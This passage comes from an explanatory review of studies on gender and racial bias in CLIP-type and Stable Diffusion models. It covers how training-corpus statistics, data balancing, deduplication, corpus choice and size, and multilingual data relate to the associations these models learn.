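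Girrbach and colleagues also tested versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They gave each version prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and generated images until they had 100 that showed exactly one person with a clear gender, or 500 in total. The share of women in these images had a correlation of 0.80 with the share in LAION-400M. A straight line explained 64% of the variation for one version and 63% for the other.

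These two models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, but the counts came from a different corpus. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two corpora to be similar, and the close fit supports this. It also means that a close fit isn't enough to identify the corpus a model was trained on. These versions of Stable Diffusion also process prompts with the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on WebImageText, so some of their associations may come from that corpus.

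### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This figure is $R^2$, which compares the errors of the line with the total variation between words:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\hat d(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\bar d\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat d(c)$ is the association that the line predicts for word $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average over all words. Suppose women appear in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the images for four words, and the model's associations are -0.4, 0.1, -0.1 and 0.4. The best-fitting line predicts -0.33, -0.11, 0.11 and 0.33. The squared errors add up to 0.098 and the total variation is 0.34, so $R^2$ is 0.71.

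If every association doubled, the model's stereotypes would be twice as strong, but $R^2$ would still be 0.71. It would also stay the same if every association fell by 0.5, although all four words would then lean toward men. $R^2$ therefore measures how well the captions predict the differences between words, not how strong the associations are or how much harm they do.

Words that occur about equally often with men and women in LAION-400M tend to lie closer to men in CLIP. Some of this overall shift toward men could come from the probe photos, if the photos of men happen to lie closer to text in general.

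The calculation also gives every word the same weight, so a word like "princess", which is on the So-B-IT list and ought to lie closer to women, can improve the fit as much as a harmful stereotype. The researchers separately tested 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, for which the correlation was positive but low. Nearly all the crime words leaned toward men in both the model and the captions, but the captions were much less useful for predicting which ones leaned furthest, partly because there were few words and they differed little.

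Even if direct co-occurrence caused all the variation it predicts, balancing it would weaken the associations by less than 60–70%. Variance is measured in squared units, so removing 71% of it would shrink a word's typical distance from the average by only 46% ($1 - \sqrt{0.29} = 0.46$). At an $R^2$ of 0.57, the distance would shrink by 34%.

### Why there is no figure for race

Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with people who are not White. About 7% of the people in LAION-400M have the label "Black". Among 100 people pictured with a given word, about seven would be expected to have that label, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 2 to 12. The other non-White groups are even rarer. Counts this noisy can't predict a model's associations well, even if the model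 learned them entirely from the captions.

As a result, the largest figure from the LAION audits, +206% for crime words and Middle Eastern people, has no comparable model result. However, Hamidieh and colleagues found that "terrorist" was the crime word that OpenCLIP linked most strongly with Middle Eastern portraits, with an effect size of 1.05. This agrees with the captions, but again only for a single word.

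### Explaining the rest

The linear fit leaves 29% to 43% of the variation in CLIP's associations unexplained. Some of this may come from indirect co-occurrence, as when "pilot" becomes associated with men through pictures of cockpits and machines, even though the word itself appears about equally often with men and women. Girrbach and colleagues consider such indirect links the most promising explanation to pursue. Measuring them would require tracing how gender associations spread from one word to others that occur near it.

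A second possibility is that the relation is curved. In CLIP, words that appear overwhelmingly with men are more strongly associated with men than a linear fit predicts. When the researchers fitted polynomial curves, however, $R^2$ rose by only one to three percentage points, so simple curves explain little of the gap.

The model might also amplify what it learns. Doubling every association leaves $R^2$ unchanged, so amplification would lower the fit only if it were stronger for some words than for others. This analysis can't show whether CLIP exaggerates the captions, because it compares a percentage with a standardised difference. For Stable Diffusion, both measures are percentages. Many words that appear mainly with women in LAION still produced mostly images of men, which is a shift toward men rather than an exaggeration of the captions.

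Measurement error probably explains much of the rest. Gender labels are sometimes wrong, and a word in a caption may not describe the person in the picture. For a word with 100 usable images, chance alone typically shifts the share of women by about five percentage points. If 10% of the variation in each measure were random noise, even a perfect relation would give an $R^2$ of only 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). The fit also depends on the choice of probe images, which is why the same model has three values of $R^2$. The true relation is therefore probably closer than the published figures indicate.

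### What an intervention adds

Pictures of nurses differ from pictures of engineers in the share of women, the clothes, the rooms and the accompanying words. A correlation can't show which of these differences the model learned from, because they occur together in the corpus.

Researchers can test the effect of training data by training two models in the same way and changing only the data. If the models differ by more than two runs on identical data would, the change in the data must be the cause. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a narrow experiment of this kind with language models. The researchers alter how often gendered pronouns occur with professions in the training text. They then give the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and test which profession it matches to the pronoun.

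For CLIP, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models on original and balanced versions of WebLI's English pairs. Their balancing method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the pair is to stay in the corpus. Let $s_k$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions group $k$ and 0 otherwise, $y_r$ the same for occupation $r$, and $\pi_k$ the share the group should have. M4 looks for weights that satisfy

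$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition brings the group close to its target share of the whole corpus. The second brings it close to the same share of the pairs for each occupation.

In the made-up corpus, 16 of the 500 photos of women and 4 of the 500 photos of men have "nurse" in the caption. One solution is to drop 12 of the "nurse" photos of women and 12 of the photos of men without "nurse" in the caption. Each group then has 488 photos, four of them with "nurse" in the caption, so the word no longer correlates directly with gender. In WebLI, the researchers could meet their conditions while keeping 90% of the pairs.

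M4 labels the image and the caption separately, using an image classifier and a search for words in the text. A combined label can hide a bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example of eight image-caption pairs in which gender and occupation are clearly correlated in the images alone and in the captions alone, but look unrelated if a label counts whenever it appears in either place.

### How balancing changes the model

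To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran each model on about 8,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the average probabilities of the labels "man" and "woman". For association bias, they measured how differently the model linked occupations with photos of men and photos of women. Balancing the training data reduced both kinds of bias without significantly changing the models' ability to tell men from women.

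The researchers also switched some models from one version of the data to the other during training. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last, even when that data made up only 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

Associations weakened gradually with more training on balanced pairs, regardless of the order of training, which is good evidence that the balanced data caused the change. A short final round of training on balanced data therefore won't do much to weaken the link between gender and occupations in an existing model, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

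They also tried balancing proxies, which are objects that might connect gender with an occupation indirectly, to remove links such as one between men and managers through briefcases. They generated the list with a language model, and it includes "briefcase", "scrubs" and "microscope". Balancing the proxies reduced representation bias further, but association bias fell by less than it had without them. The researchers think the extra conditions competed with the original ones. They also point out that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can sometimes strengthen the indirect link.

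In a later experiment, they trained SigLIP models on a filtered part of WebLI, some with balancing (including the proxies) and some without. They showed each model one random photo of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test photos | Original data | Balanced data | Relative change |
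|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8% | 29.9% | -23% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2% | 33.7% | -12% |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4% | 20.5% | -28% |

A gap of 38.8% means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and after balancing it still did so 65% of the time. Because the largest gap depends on a single occupation, the smallest change, on UTKFace, could partly be chance.

Most of the association thus survived a procedure designed to remove its direct source. The reductions of 12% to 28% are smaller than the 34% to 46% that the LAION fit would imply if direct co-occurrence caused all of the association it predicts. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different corpora and measures, but it suggests that counting how often one word appears with one group misses much of what a model learns from. M4 also misses people and occupations that its classifier and word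 search do not recognise, and the proxies may have weakened its effect.

These experiments covered only gender and occupations, and a correction for gender may not help with race. Hamidieh and colleagues audited four models, including DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP adjusted to reduce gender bias. DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. Its developers changed the model and not the corpus, so this result is not a test of data balancing. DebiasCLIP also had a different architecture from the OpenAI model in the comparison.

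### The effect on accuracy

Balancing made Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' CLIP models better at classifying pictures on average, but worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced this to the number of people in the data. Their balancing method, M4, had removed about 25% of the adults that an object detector found in the images. ImageNet, a classification test, has few labels for people, while around 40% of the images in COCO, a caption-matching test, have captions that mention people.

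The researchers tested this explanation by removing pairs with people at random, without trying to balance the corpus. Classification again improved and caption matching got worse, so the loss of people explains the change in accuracy. A developer might avoid that change by balancing the corpus without making people rarer. In another test, the researchers kept the pairs and replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones. This had little effect on accuracy, but it would leave fewer captions from which a model could learn the difference between men and women.

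The SigLIP experiment showed no such trade-off. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5% with balanced data. On COCO, a correct caption was among the model's top five choices for 87.1% of images, up from 86.0%. Better data and a different training method seem to have offset the loss in performance, although the differences are small and each figure comes from a single model.

### Balanced data in SigLIP 2

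Tschannen and colleagues later used this method for Google's SigLIP 2 (2025), filtering WebLI to reduce both the imbalance between men and women and the links between gender and occupations. The drop in representation bias from 35.5% to 7.3%, mentioned in the first section, is typical of the larger models. In the smaller "base" models, it fell from 35–37% to 17–20%.

SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and more multilingual data, so this is not a controlled test of balancing. The added languages are unlikely to have caused the drop, since an earlier multilingual SigLIP model had a bias of 37.3%, compared with 7.2% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. The new objectives are harder to rule out as a cause.

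The weaker result for the base models may come from an extra stage at the end of their training, in which a larger model helped choose the training examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found that the last data a model is trained on strongly affects representation bias, so this stage could have undone some of the balancing. Larger models may also simply benefit more from balanced data.

Tschannen and colleagues report no score for the association between gender and occupations, although reducing it was one aim of their data filtering. Their results therefore cover only the kind of bias that was easier to change in the earlier experiments. A SigLIP 2 model could be less likely to match a car with "man" and still associate nurses with women.

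### Removing duplicates and replacing pictures

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one CLIP model on the 375 million LAION-400M pairs they could still download. They trained two more on half-size versions of that set, from which they had removed similar images.

The researchers made the first half-size version with an existing method, SemDeDup, which sorts images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings, finds sets of near-duplicates in each cluster and keeps the image in each set that is farthest from the cluster's centre. They made the second with their own method, FairDeDup. It uses a list of 110 groups, defined by combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and keeps the image that best matches the group least represented so far in the cluster. Because FairDeDup balances groups within each cluster, it can't make up for a lack of female doctors by keeping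 more female nurses.

SemDeDup increased the differences between men and women compared with the full corpus, while its effects for skin tone and age were mixed. FairDeDup gave better results than SemDeDup in nearly all cases. The comparison between these two half-size versions of the corpus is more reliable than comparisons with the full corpus, because their models trained for the same time, while the full-corpus model trained for about twice as long. One of the main tests measured how accurately the models recognised different kinds of people, such as those in particular occupations, so it reflects gaps in accuracy more than associations.

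In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) took 2.8 million image-caption pairs from Google's Conceptual Captions and replaced between 20% and 100% of the images with ones that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They trained OpenCLIP three times at each replacement level and averaged the results.

As Stable Diffusion images replaced real photos in the training data, bias rose on some measures and fell on others. Stable Diffusion's images are known to contain stereotypes, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photos may already have contained much the same bias. They also note that Stable Diffusion often produced blurred faces, from which a model can learn less about gender, age or ethnicity. Their corpus was about 130 times smaller than CLIP's, and a larger corpus with clearer generated faces might give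 a different result.

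## Comparing models trained on curated and scraped data

Few teams can afford to retrain a large model on an altered corpus, so most comparisons of curated and scraped data use public models. The OpenCLIP library offers OpenAI's original models as well as many trained on LAION, DataComp and other corpora. In the largest comparison, models trained on LAION and on OpenAI's WebImageText have almost the same average level of association. Studies of particular labels, such as "criminal", find differences, but the corpus that looks worse varies with the encoder and the test photos.

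### 131 models in one regression

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 embedding association tests on each of 131 models: nine from OpenAI, 29 from a study of scaling that used English parts of LAION, and 93 others from OpenCLIP. The models range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and come from 26 training datasets. To separate the influence of the dataset from that of the model, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression to the 3,406 effect sizes:

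$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{corpus}+\beta_4\log(\text{corpus size})+u_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ indexes individual results and $j$ indexes groups of similar tests, such as those that compare pictures of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words. The term $u_j$ gives each group its own average and sensitivity to model and corpus size. The coefficient $\beta_3$ has a separate value for each family of corpora, relative to Conceptual 12M. Ghate and colleagues chose this baseline because they expected it to produce the least bias. A value of 0.3 means that $d$ is on average 0.3 higher than for a model of the same type and size trained on Conceptual 12M, after adjusting for corpus size.

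| Corpus family | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data Filtering Networks (DFN) | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| WebImageText (OpenAI) | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
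| YFCC (15 million photos) | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

The gap between WebImageText and LAION is 0.018, which is negligible next to a standard deviation of about 0.77 across all the results. The gap may be small partly because LAION's creators filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta built MetaCLIP without any CLIP filter and its coefficient is only 0.037 below WebImageText's.

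None of the architecture coefficients was significant at the 0.01 threshold Ghate and colleagues used, and the number of parameters had almost no effect (coefficient 0.010, p = 0.59). They conclude that the choice of dataset matters most, and that filtering a corpus for better performance tends to increase bias, especially when a neural network does the filtering.

The DFN result fits this conclusion, but other rows of the table don't. LAION's filter is also a neural network, yet LAION has one of the lowest coefficients. DataComp-1B is a heavily filtered subset of CommonPool, and the DataComp family scores slightly lower than the CommonPool family, though the CommonPool family also includes some filtered versions. Something more specific than the use of a neural network therefore sets DFN apart.

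The Conceptual 12M baseline is also weak. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, later used 194 models from the same library, at most two of which were trained on Conceptual 12M. If Ghate and colleagues had equally few, every coefficient in the table depends on a comparison with one or two models, which makes the confidence intervals wide. Because all the corpora are compared with the same baseline, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between DFN and LAION. Ghate and colleagues do not report a direct test of that difference.

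They suggest that Conceptual 12M may produce less bias because Google replaced people's names with a generic token. The dataset's small size could also explain the result, since a model that has learned less tends to have weaker associations of every kind. The regression adjusts for size, but it can't do this reliably when each family covers only a narrow range of sizes.

### Flowers, weapons and people

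Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, rather than groups of people. These tests produced the strongest associations, with an average $d$ of 1.34 for flowers and 1.49 for instruments. The averages for social groups were 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age.

More accurate models had stronger associations on the tests without people. Ghate and colleagues compared $d$ with average performance on 35 image tasks and found correlations from 0.44 to 0.82 for flowers and instruments. For social groups, they report a positive correlation only for race in tests that use pictures alone (0.35). For gender, the correlation was negative in two kinds of test, so the association with pleasantness shifted from women toward men in more accurate models.

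A corpus that produces accurate models, as DFN does, could therefore get a high coefficient without strengthening any stereotype about people. Ghate and colleagues did not run the regression on social groups alone, and their appendix reports averages for each type of test only across all corpora. So how the corpora rank on stereotypes about people is unknown.

If LAION models had the average score of about 1.42 on the eight of 26 tests that involve flowers or weapons, and DFN models had the maximum of 2, that difference of 0.58 would raise DFN's overall average by roughly 0.18. The gap between the two coefficients is 0.275, so the tests about people probably contribute too, unless the rest is estimation error.

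The regression is also flawed because it uses the sign of $d$. When Ghate and colleagues compared pictures of people with words, the average result for race was negative, meaning that pictures of African Americans were closer to pleasant words than pictures of European Americans were. Pictures of old people were also closer to pleasant words than pictures of young people were. If training on a different corpus moved one of these scores from -0.4 to 0, the association would disappear, but the regression would count the change as an increase in bias.

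Positive and negative results can also cancel out. The average for age is close to zero, but its standard deviation is 0.74, so many models have strong associations in one direction or the other. Similarly, LAION and WebImageText could produce different stereotypes about race and gender and still have nearly equal coefficients.

### The same encoder on two corpora

Al Sahili and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing models with the same encoder. They used a small encoder, ViT-B/32, and a large one, ViT-L/14, each trained on WebImageText, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The first two corpora are the same size, so comparing models trained on them changes the data source but not the encoder or the number of pairs. Hamidieh and colleagues instead compared OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with a much larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, so the encoder and corpus size changed along with the source.

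Al Sahili and colleagues report inconsistent results. They write in the published abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but in the results section they write that the LAION models are more gender-biased. Their tables of differences between models repeat some rows under the wrong model, and the main table mostly contradicts the abstract. The following figures come from the main table and cover the two corpora of 400 million pairs.

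| Test photos | Encoder | Gender skew, crime labels (OpenAI / LAION) | Race skew, crime labels (OpenAI / LAION) | Images given a crime label (OpenAI / LAION) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Large | 0.23 / 2.18 | 5.28 / 2.76 | 13% / 3% |
| FairFace | Small | 1.19 / 0.45 | 1.81 / 1.64 | 8% / 6% |
| PATA | Large | 0.20 / 3.10 | 1.54 / 2.18 | 5% / 8% |
| PATA | Small | 1.09 / 1.86 | 3.59 / 0.69 | 3% / 8% |

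The LAION models have more gender skew than OpenAI's in three of the four comparisons and less race skew in three. With the small encoder on FairFace, OpenAI's model has more of both. The corpora seem to lead to different patterns, but neither is fairer overall, and a study of one encoder and one set of photos could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which it used.

Models with very different skews can also have similar gender gaps in percentage points. On FairFace, the large encoder has a skew of 2.18 and labels 3% of portraits, which implies rates of roughly 4.6% for one gender and 1.4% for the other, a gap of about 3 points. OpenAI's model has about a tenth of the skew, 0.23, but labels 13% of portraits, which implies rates of about 14.3% and 11.7%, a gap of just under 3 points.

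Max Skew also doesn't show which group receives the label more often. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) repeated OpenAI's 2021 audit with a third OpenAI encoder, ViT-B/16. The model gave crime labels to 26.9% of White portraits, 8.8% of Middle Eastern, 4.8% of Latino, 3.0% of Black and 2.7% of Indian ones, and to 0.5% in each of the East Asian and Southeast Asian groups. If the large OpenAI encoder behaves similarly, its race skew of 5.28 mainly reflects crime labels on White faces.

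In the same test, no group received non-human labels more than 0.2% of the time, but the rate for Black people in the 2021 audit was about 14%. The encoder or the wording of the captions may explain the difference. Berg and colleagues put "a photo of a" before each label, but could not tell from the 2021 audit whether OpenAI had done the same.

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested negative words for two kinds of trait, communion (roughly, warmth toward others) and agency (roughly, competence and drive). Among models trained on 400 million pairs, OpenAI's assigned negative communion words more often than the LAION models in all four comparisons. On FairFace, the rates with the large encoder were 55% for OpenAI's model and 20% for the LAION model, and with the small encoder they were 62% and 16%. This is the study's most consistent difference between the two corpora, and it concerns how often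 a model assigns negative words to people overall rather than how much that rate varies between groups.

Al Sahili and colleagues report using images 336 pixels wide for the large encoder, although OpenCLIP's preprocessing for the large LAION models uses 224. This difference could affect the large encoder's results.

They also tried three ways to reduce bias without retraining the encoders. Bias Prompts removes gender and race directions from the text embeddings, Prompt Array, from Berg and colleagues, adds learned tokens to the start of a query, and SANER trains a small extra layer to make neutral descriptions equally close to their male and female versions. None worked reliably. For example, on FairFace, Bias Prompts cut the gender skew of OpenAI's small model from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised that model's share of crime labels from 8% to 28%. It also raised the large model's gender skew from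 0.23 to 1.09.

### From 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues studied the effect of enlarging the training corpus while still drawing it from LAION. They used 597 photos from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people photographed had identified their own race and gender from a short list. The models matched each photo to one of eight labels: "human being" and the seven non-human and crime-related labels from OpenAI's 2021 audit.

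The study covers 14 models, but only three encoder types have a version trained on each corpus, LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Several of the 14 are snapshots of the same training run, saved after successive passes through the data. The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" after training on each corpus.

| Group | ViT-B/16 (small) | ViT-B/32 (small) | ViT-L/14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
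| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

The rate rose for every group with the large encoder, most for Latino and Black men, but fell with the small encoders for every group except White women with ViT-B/16. The increases of "65%" and "69%" for Black and Latino men in the paper's abstract are percentage points. The label became about 6 times as common for Black men and 37 times as common for Latino men.

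However, much of the increase came from a switch between two crime-related labels. In the paper's breakdown of the large encoder's predictions, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, but the total share of crime-related labels barely changed for Black, Latino and White men, and it fell by 50 points for Asian men. The total rose most for White women, by 55 points, and Latina women, by 41.

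Birhane and colleagues also report that non-human labels became less common with more data. Their rate was already close to zero with LAION-400M, and judging by the breakdown, the whole decrease seems to come from three photographs, all classified by ViT-B/32. The evidence for an improvement is therefore far weaker than the evidence for a change in the "criminal" label.

The list of labels probably contributes to the high rates. Seven of the eight labels are offensive, and people rarely caption a portrait with the only harmless one, "human being". When Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same large encoder on FairFace with a different procedure, it gave crime labels to 3% of portraits after training on either LAION corpus. Birhane and colleagues attribute the increase in bias directly to the larger dataset, although they acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", a different caption template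 or other encoders could reverse their results.

That attribution is uncertain because other things changed along with corpus size. LAION accepted pairs with lower CLIP scores into the larger corpus, and an earlier audit found a slightly higher rate of hateful captions in it. The large encoder also trained on about 13 billion examples in 32 passes through LAION-400M, while the LAION-2B version trained on 32 billion. For the small encoders, the reported LAION-400M percentages are consistent only with averages over four models, including variants with a slightly different design.

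### Does more data mean more bias?

Berg and colleagues concluded the opposite, that models trained on more data are less biased. For each of nine models, they retrieved the 1,000 FairFace portraits closest to captions such as "a photo of a smart person". They then divided the more common gender's share by the share it should have, and took the logarithm. This measure, MaxSkew, differs from the one Al Sahili and colleagues use, despite the name.

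The average score was 0.20 for the four models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, 0.24 for four trained on 15 million Flickr photos, and 0.29 for one trained on 5.6 million captioned images and video clips. If each gender should make up half of the portraits, these scores mean that the more common gender makes up about 61%, 63% and 67% of them.

These differences are small, and the corpora differ in both source and size. The training method also affects the score. When the Flickr model with the ViT-B/16 encoder also learned to match altered copies of the same image, its score fell from 0.259 to 0.231. OpenAI's model with that encoder scored 0.233, though it was trained on about 27 times as many pairs.

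Ghate and colleagues write that their finding on corpus size contradicts Berg and colleagues, because size had no significant effect. The coefficient for size was 0.062 (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.121, p = 0.037), which would count as a small increase in bias at the common 5% threshold but not at the paper's stricter 1% threshold. But part of the increase may come from flowers and insects, since larger corpora tend to produce more accurate models.

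Al Sahili and colleagues claim a much clearer effect, writing that every measure of bias got worse for OpenCLIP when LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. But in their main table, only 14 of the 24 skew scores rose, and 10 fell. Race and gender skew for crime labels rose in six of eight cases, while eight of the other 16 scores rose and eight fell. The share of images with a crime label stayed the same or fell by one percentage point.

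These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Berg and colleagues studied corpora of up to 400 million pairs, while the two LAION comparisons start at that size, so bias could fall as corpora grow to 400 million pairs and rise beyond that. The studies also measure different things, and a larger corpus might make a model's search results more balanced by gender while making the model choose "criminal" more often from a list of insults.

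In Birhane and colleagues' own table, the same increase in LAION data went with large changes in opposite directions for small and large encoders. This is the strongest evidence against a general rule about how more data affects bias. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the large encoder's gender skew for crime labels rose on one set of photos and fell on the other. Any consistent effect of more data on bias would have to be small compared with the effects of the encoder, the photos and the list of labels.

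### When the measure is accuracy

Sarridis and colleagues compared how well 194 models avoid misleading clues. One test asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and models typically do worst on blond men. The other asks whether a car is a city type or a country type, when the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer, as with a pickup truck pasted into a city street. They recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst.

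By this measure, LAION-400M comes out ahead of WebImageText. The comparison below uses the same encoders and the same number of training pairs.

| Encoder | Hair colour (OpenAI / LAION) | Car type (OpenAI / LAION) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.2% / 77.4% | 51.2% / 66.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% / 81.9% | 29.6% / 52.0% |

Models trained on DFN-5B did especially well, with averages of 86.2% for hair colour and 77.0% for cars. DFN has the highest coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression, yet its models are among the best in this comparison. Both results can be correct, because a model can recognise blond men reliably and still place some groups closer to pleasant words.

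Models trained on more data tended to do better on both tests, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair colour and 0.41 for cars. The number of parameters correlated less strongly with results, at only 0.05 for cars. This supports the view that larger corpora help with errors caused by misleading clues, but it doesn't show that they help with stereotypes, and the car test involves no people.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit curation alone with a gain of 25 percentage points on the car test. They compared DFNDR-2B, an extension of DFN, with a corpus of 2.5 billion pairs that they call unfiltered but that is probably the full version of MetaCLIP, which Meta selected with a query list. The models trained on DFNDR-2B also had a different design and training method, so data selection can't be the only cause. Comparing CommonPool and DataComp at about a billion pairs is a better check on filtering.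 Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on the car test. For hair colour, the averages were 52.7% for CommonPool and 81.1% for DataComp, although the encoders were not matched.

### What released models can isolate

Researchers can use public models to compare corpora of the same size while holding the encoder constant, as Al Sahili and colleagues did with WebImageText and LAION-400M. MetaCLIP's 400-million-pair version would be a useful third corpus, because Meta tried to reproduce OpenAI's selection method with images from Common Crawl. If models trained on it had the same associations as OpenAI's, the selection method would be a more likely cause than the unknown websites OpenAI used.

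The effect of corpus size can also be studied more carefully. Ramos and colleagues used a suite of 29 LAION models, also included by Ghate and colleagues, which vary in encoder, corpus size and number of training examples. Researchers could compare models within this suite that have the same length of training, which differed by a factor of about 2.5 in Birhane and colleagues' test of the large encoder.

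Comparing released models can't show which part of a corpus causes a difference in their associations. WebImageText and LAION differ in their sources, selection rules and probably their mix of languages and websites, and all of these change at once between a model trained on one and a model trained on the other. Batch size and other training settings may change as well.

Chance also makes the comparison harder, because developers usually release only one training run for each combination of corpus and encoder. Two runs on identical data could give different results, and one run isn't enough to measure how much they vary. The car test suggests the variation may be large. Three SigLIP 2 models of increasing size, all trained on WebLI with the same image resolution, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%, which is hard to explain by size alone.

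DataComp provides the best public material for studying the effect of filtering. It trained models on the raw CommonPool and on filtered selections from it, with the same encoders and a fixed training procedure. Ghate and colleagues included many of these models but combined them into two broad families. Comparing raw and filtered models in matched pairs, using only the tests about people, would be an easy way to find out whether filtering strengthens stereotypes.

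## English-only data and knowledge of the world's cultures

A model needs enough captioned pictures of a country's towers, kitchens and festivals to recognise them, while its stereotypes about the country's people depend on the words in captions of those people. For example, a hypothetical corpus might have 10,000 pictures from Iran, including landmarks and weddings, but mention war or crime in half the captions for Iranian men. A model trained on it would recognise far more of Iran than one trained on a corpus with no pictures from the country, but it would also learn a worse stereotype.

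Most CLIP-type models have learned mainly from English captions, either because the developers kept only those or because a CLIP filter favored them. Several teams have measured how much this harms recognition, but its effect on stereotypes is much less clear.

### Three versions of WebLI

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared SigLIP models trained on three versions of WebLI, Google's multilingual web corpus. The first version had only image-caption pairs with English captions, the second had captions in every language, and the third had the same images as the second but with all captions machine-translated into English. The researchers trained each model on 10 billion pairs, and trained three models on each version to measure how much results vary by chance.

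| Test | Task | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLDv2 | Name landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| Dollar Street | Name household items in 63 countries | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| MaRVL | Name concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.30% | 69.09% | 69.96% |
| GeoDE | Name common objects from six world regions | 91.82% | 92.00% | 92.84% |
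| ImageNet | Name objects in mostly Western photos | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |
| COCO | Find the right caption for a photo | 59.28% | 55.81% | 54.00% |

In the landmark test, each model identifies the landmark in a photo by choosing from the English names of 884 landmarks. For a photo of the Milad Tower in Tehran, the English-only model chose the CN Tower in Toronto, while the global model chose correctly. Both are tall concrete towers with a pod near the top, so this is a natural mistake for a model that has seen many captions with "CN Tower" and few with "Milad Tower". The English-only model also mistook São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

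Pouget and colleagues write that both global versions beat the English-only one by a significant margin on all four tests of cultural diversity. Their table supports this for the translated version, but without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The test labels are in English, so a model trained on captions in a hundred languages has had less training on the words in those labels.

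Training on global data lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points with translated captions and 3.6 points without translation. This is probably partly because the length of training was fixed. If about a third of the global captions were originally in English, as in a later and larger version of WebLI, the global models trained on only about a third as many originally English image-caption pairs as the English-only models did. More than half of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Britain, so replacing training pictures from those countries with pictures from elsewhere removes examples that are useful for ImageNet.

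### Poor homes and the origin of a photo

Dollar Street records the monthly income of each home. The English-only model correctly named 29.9% of the items in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Removing the language filter and training on translated global data reduced the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points. Very poor households probably post few captioned photos of household items such as stoves in any language, which would limit how much a broader mix of languages can help.

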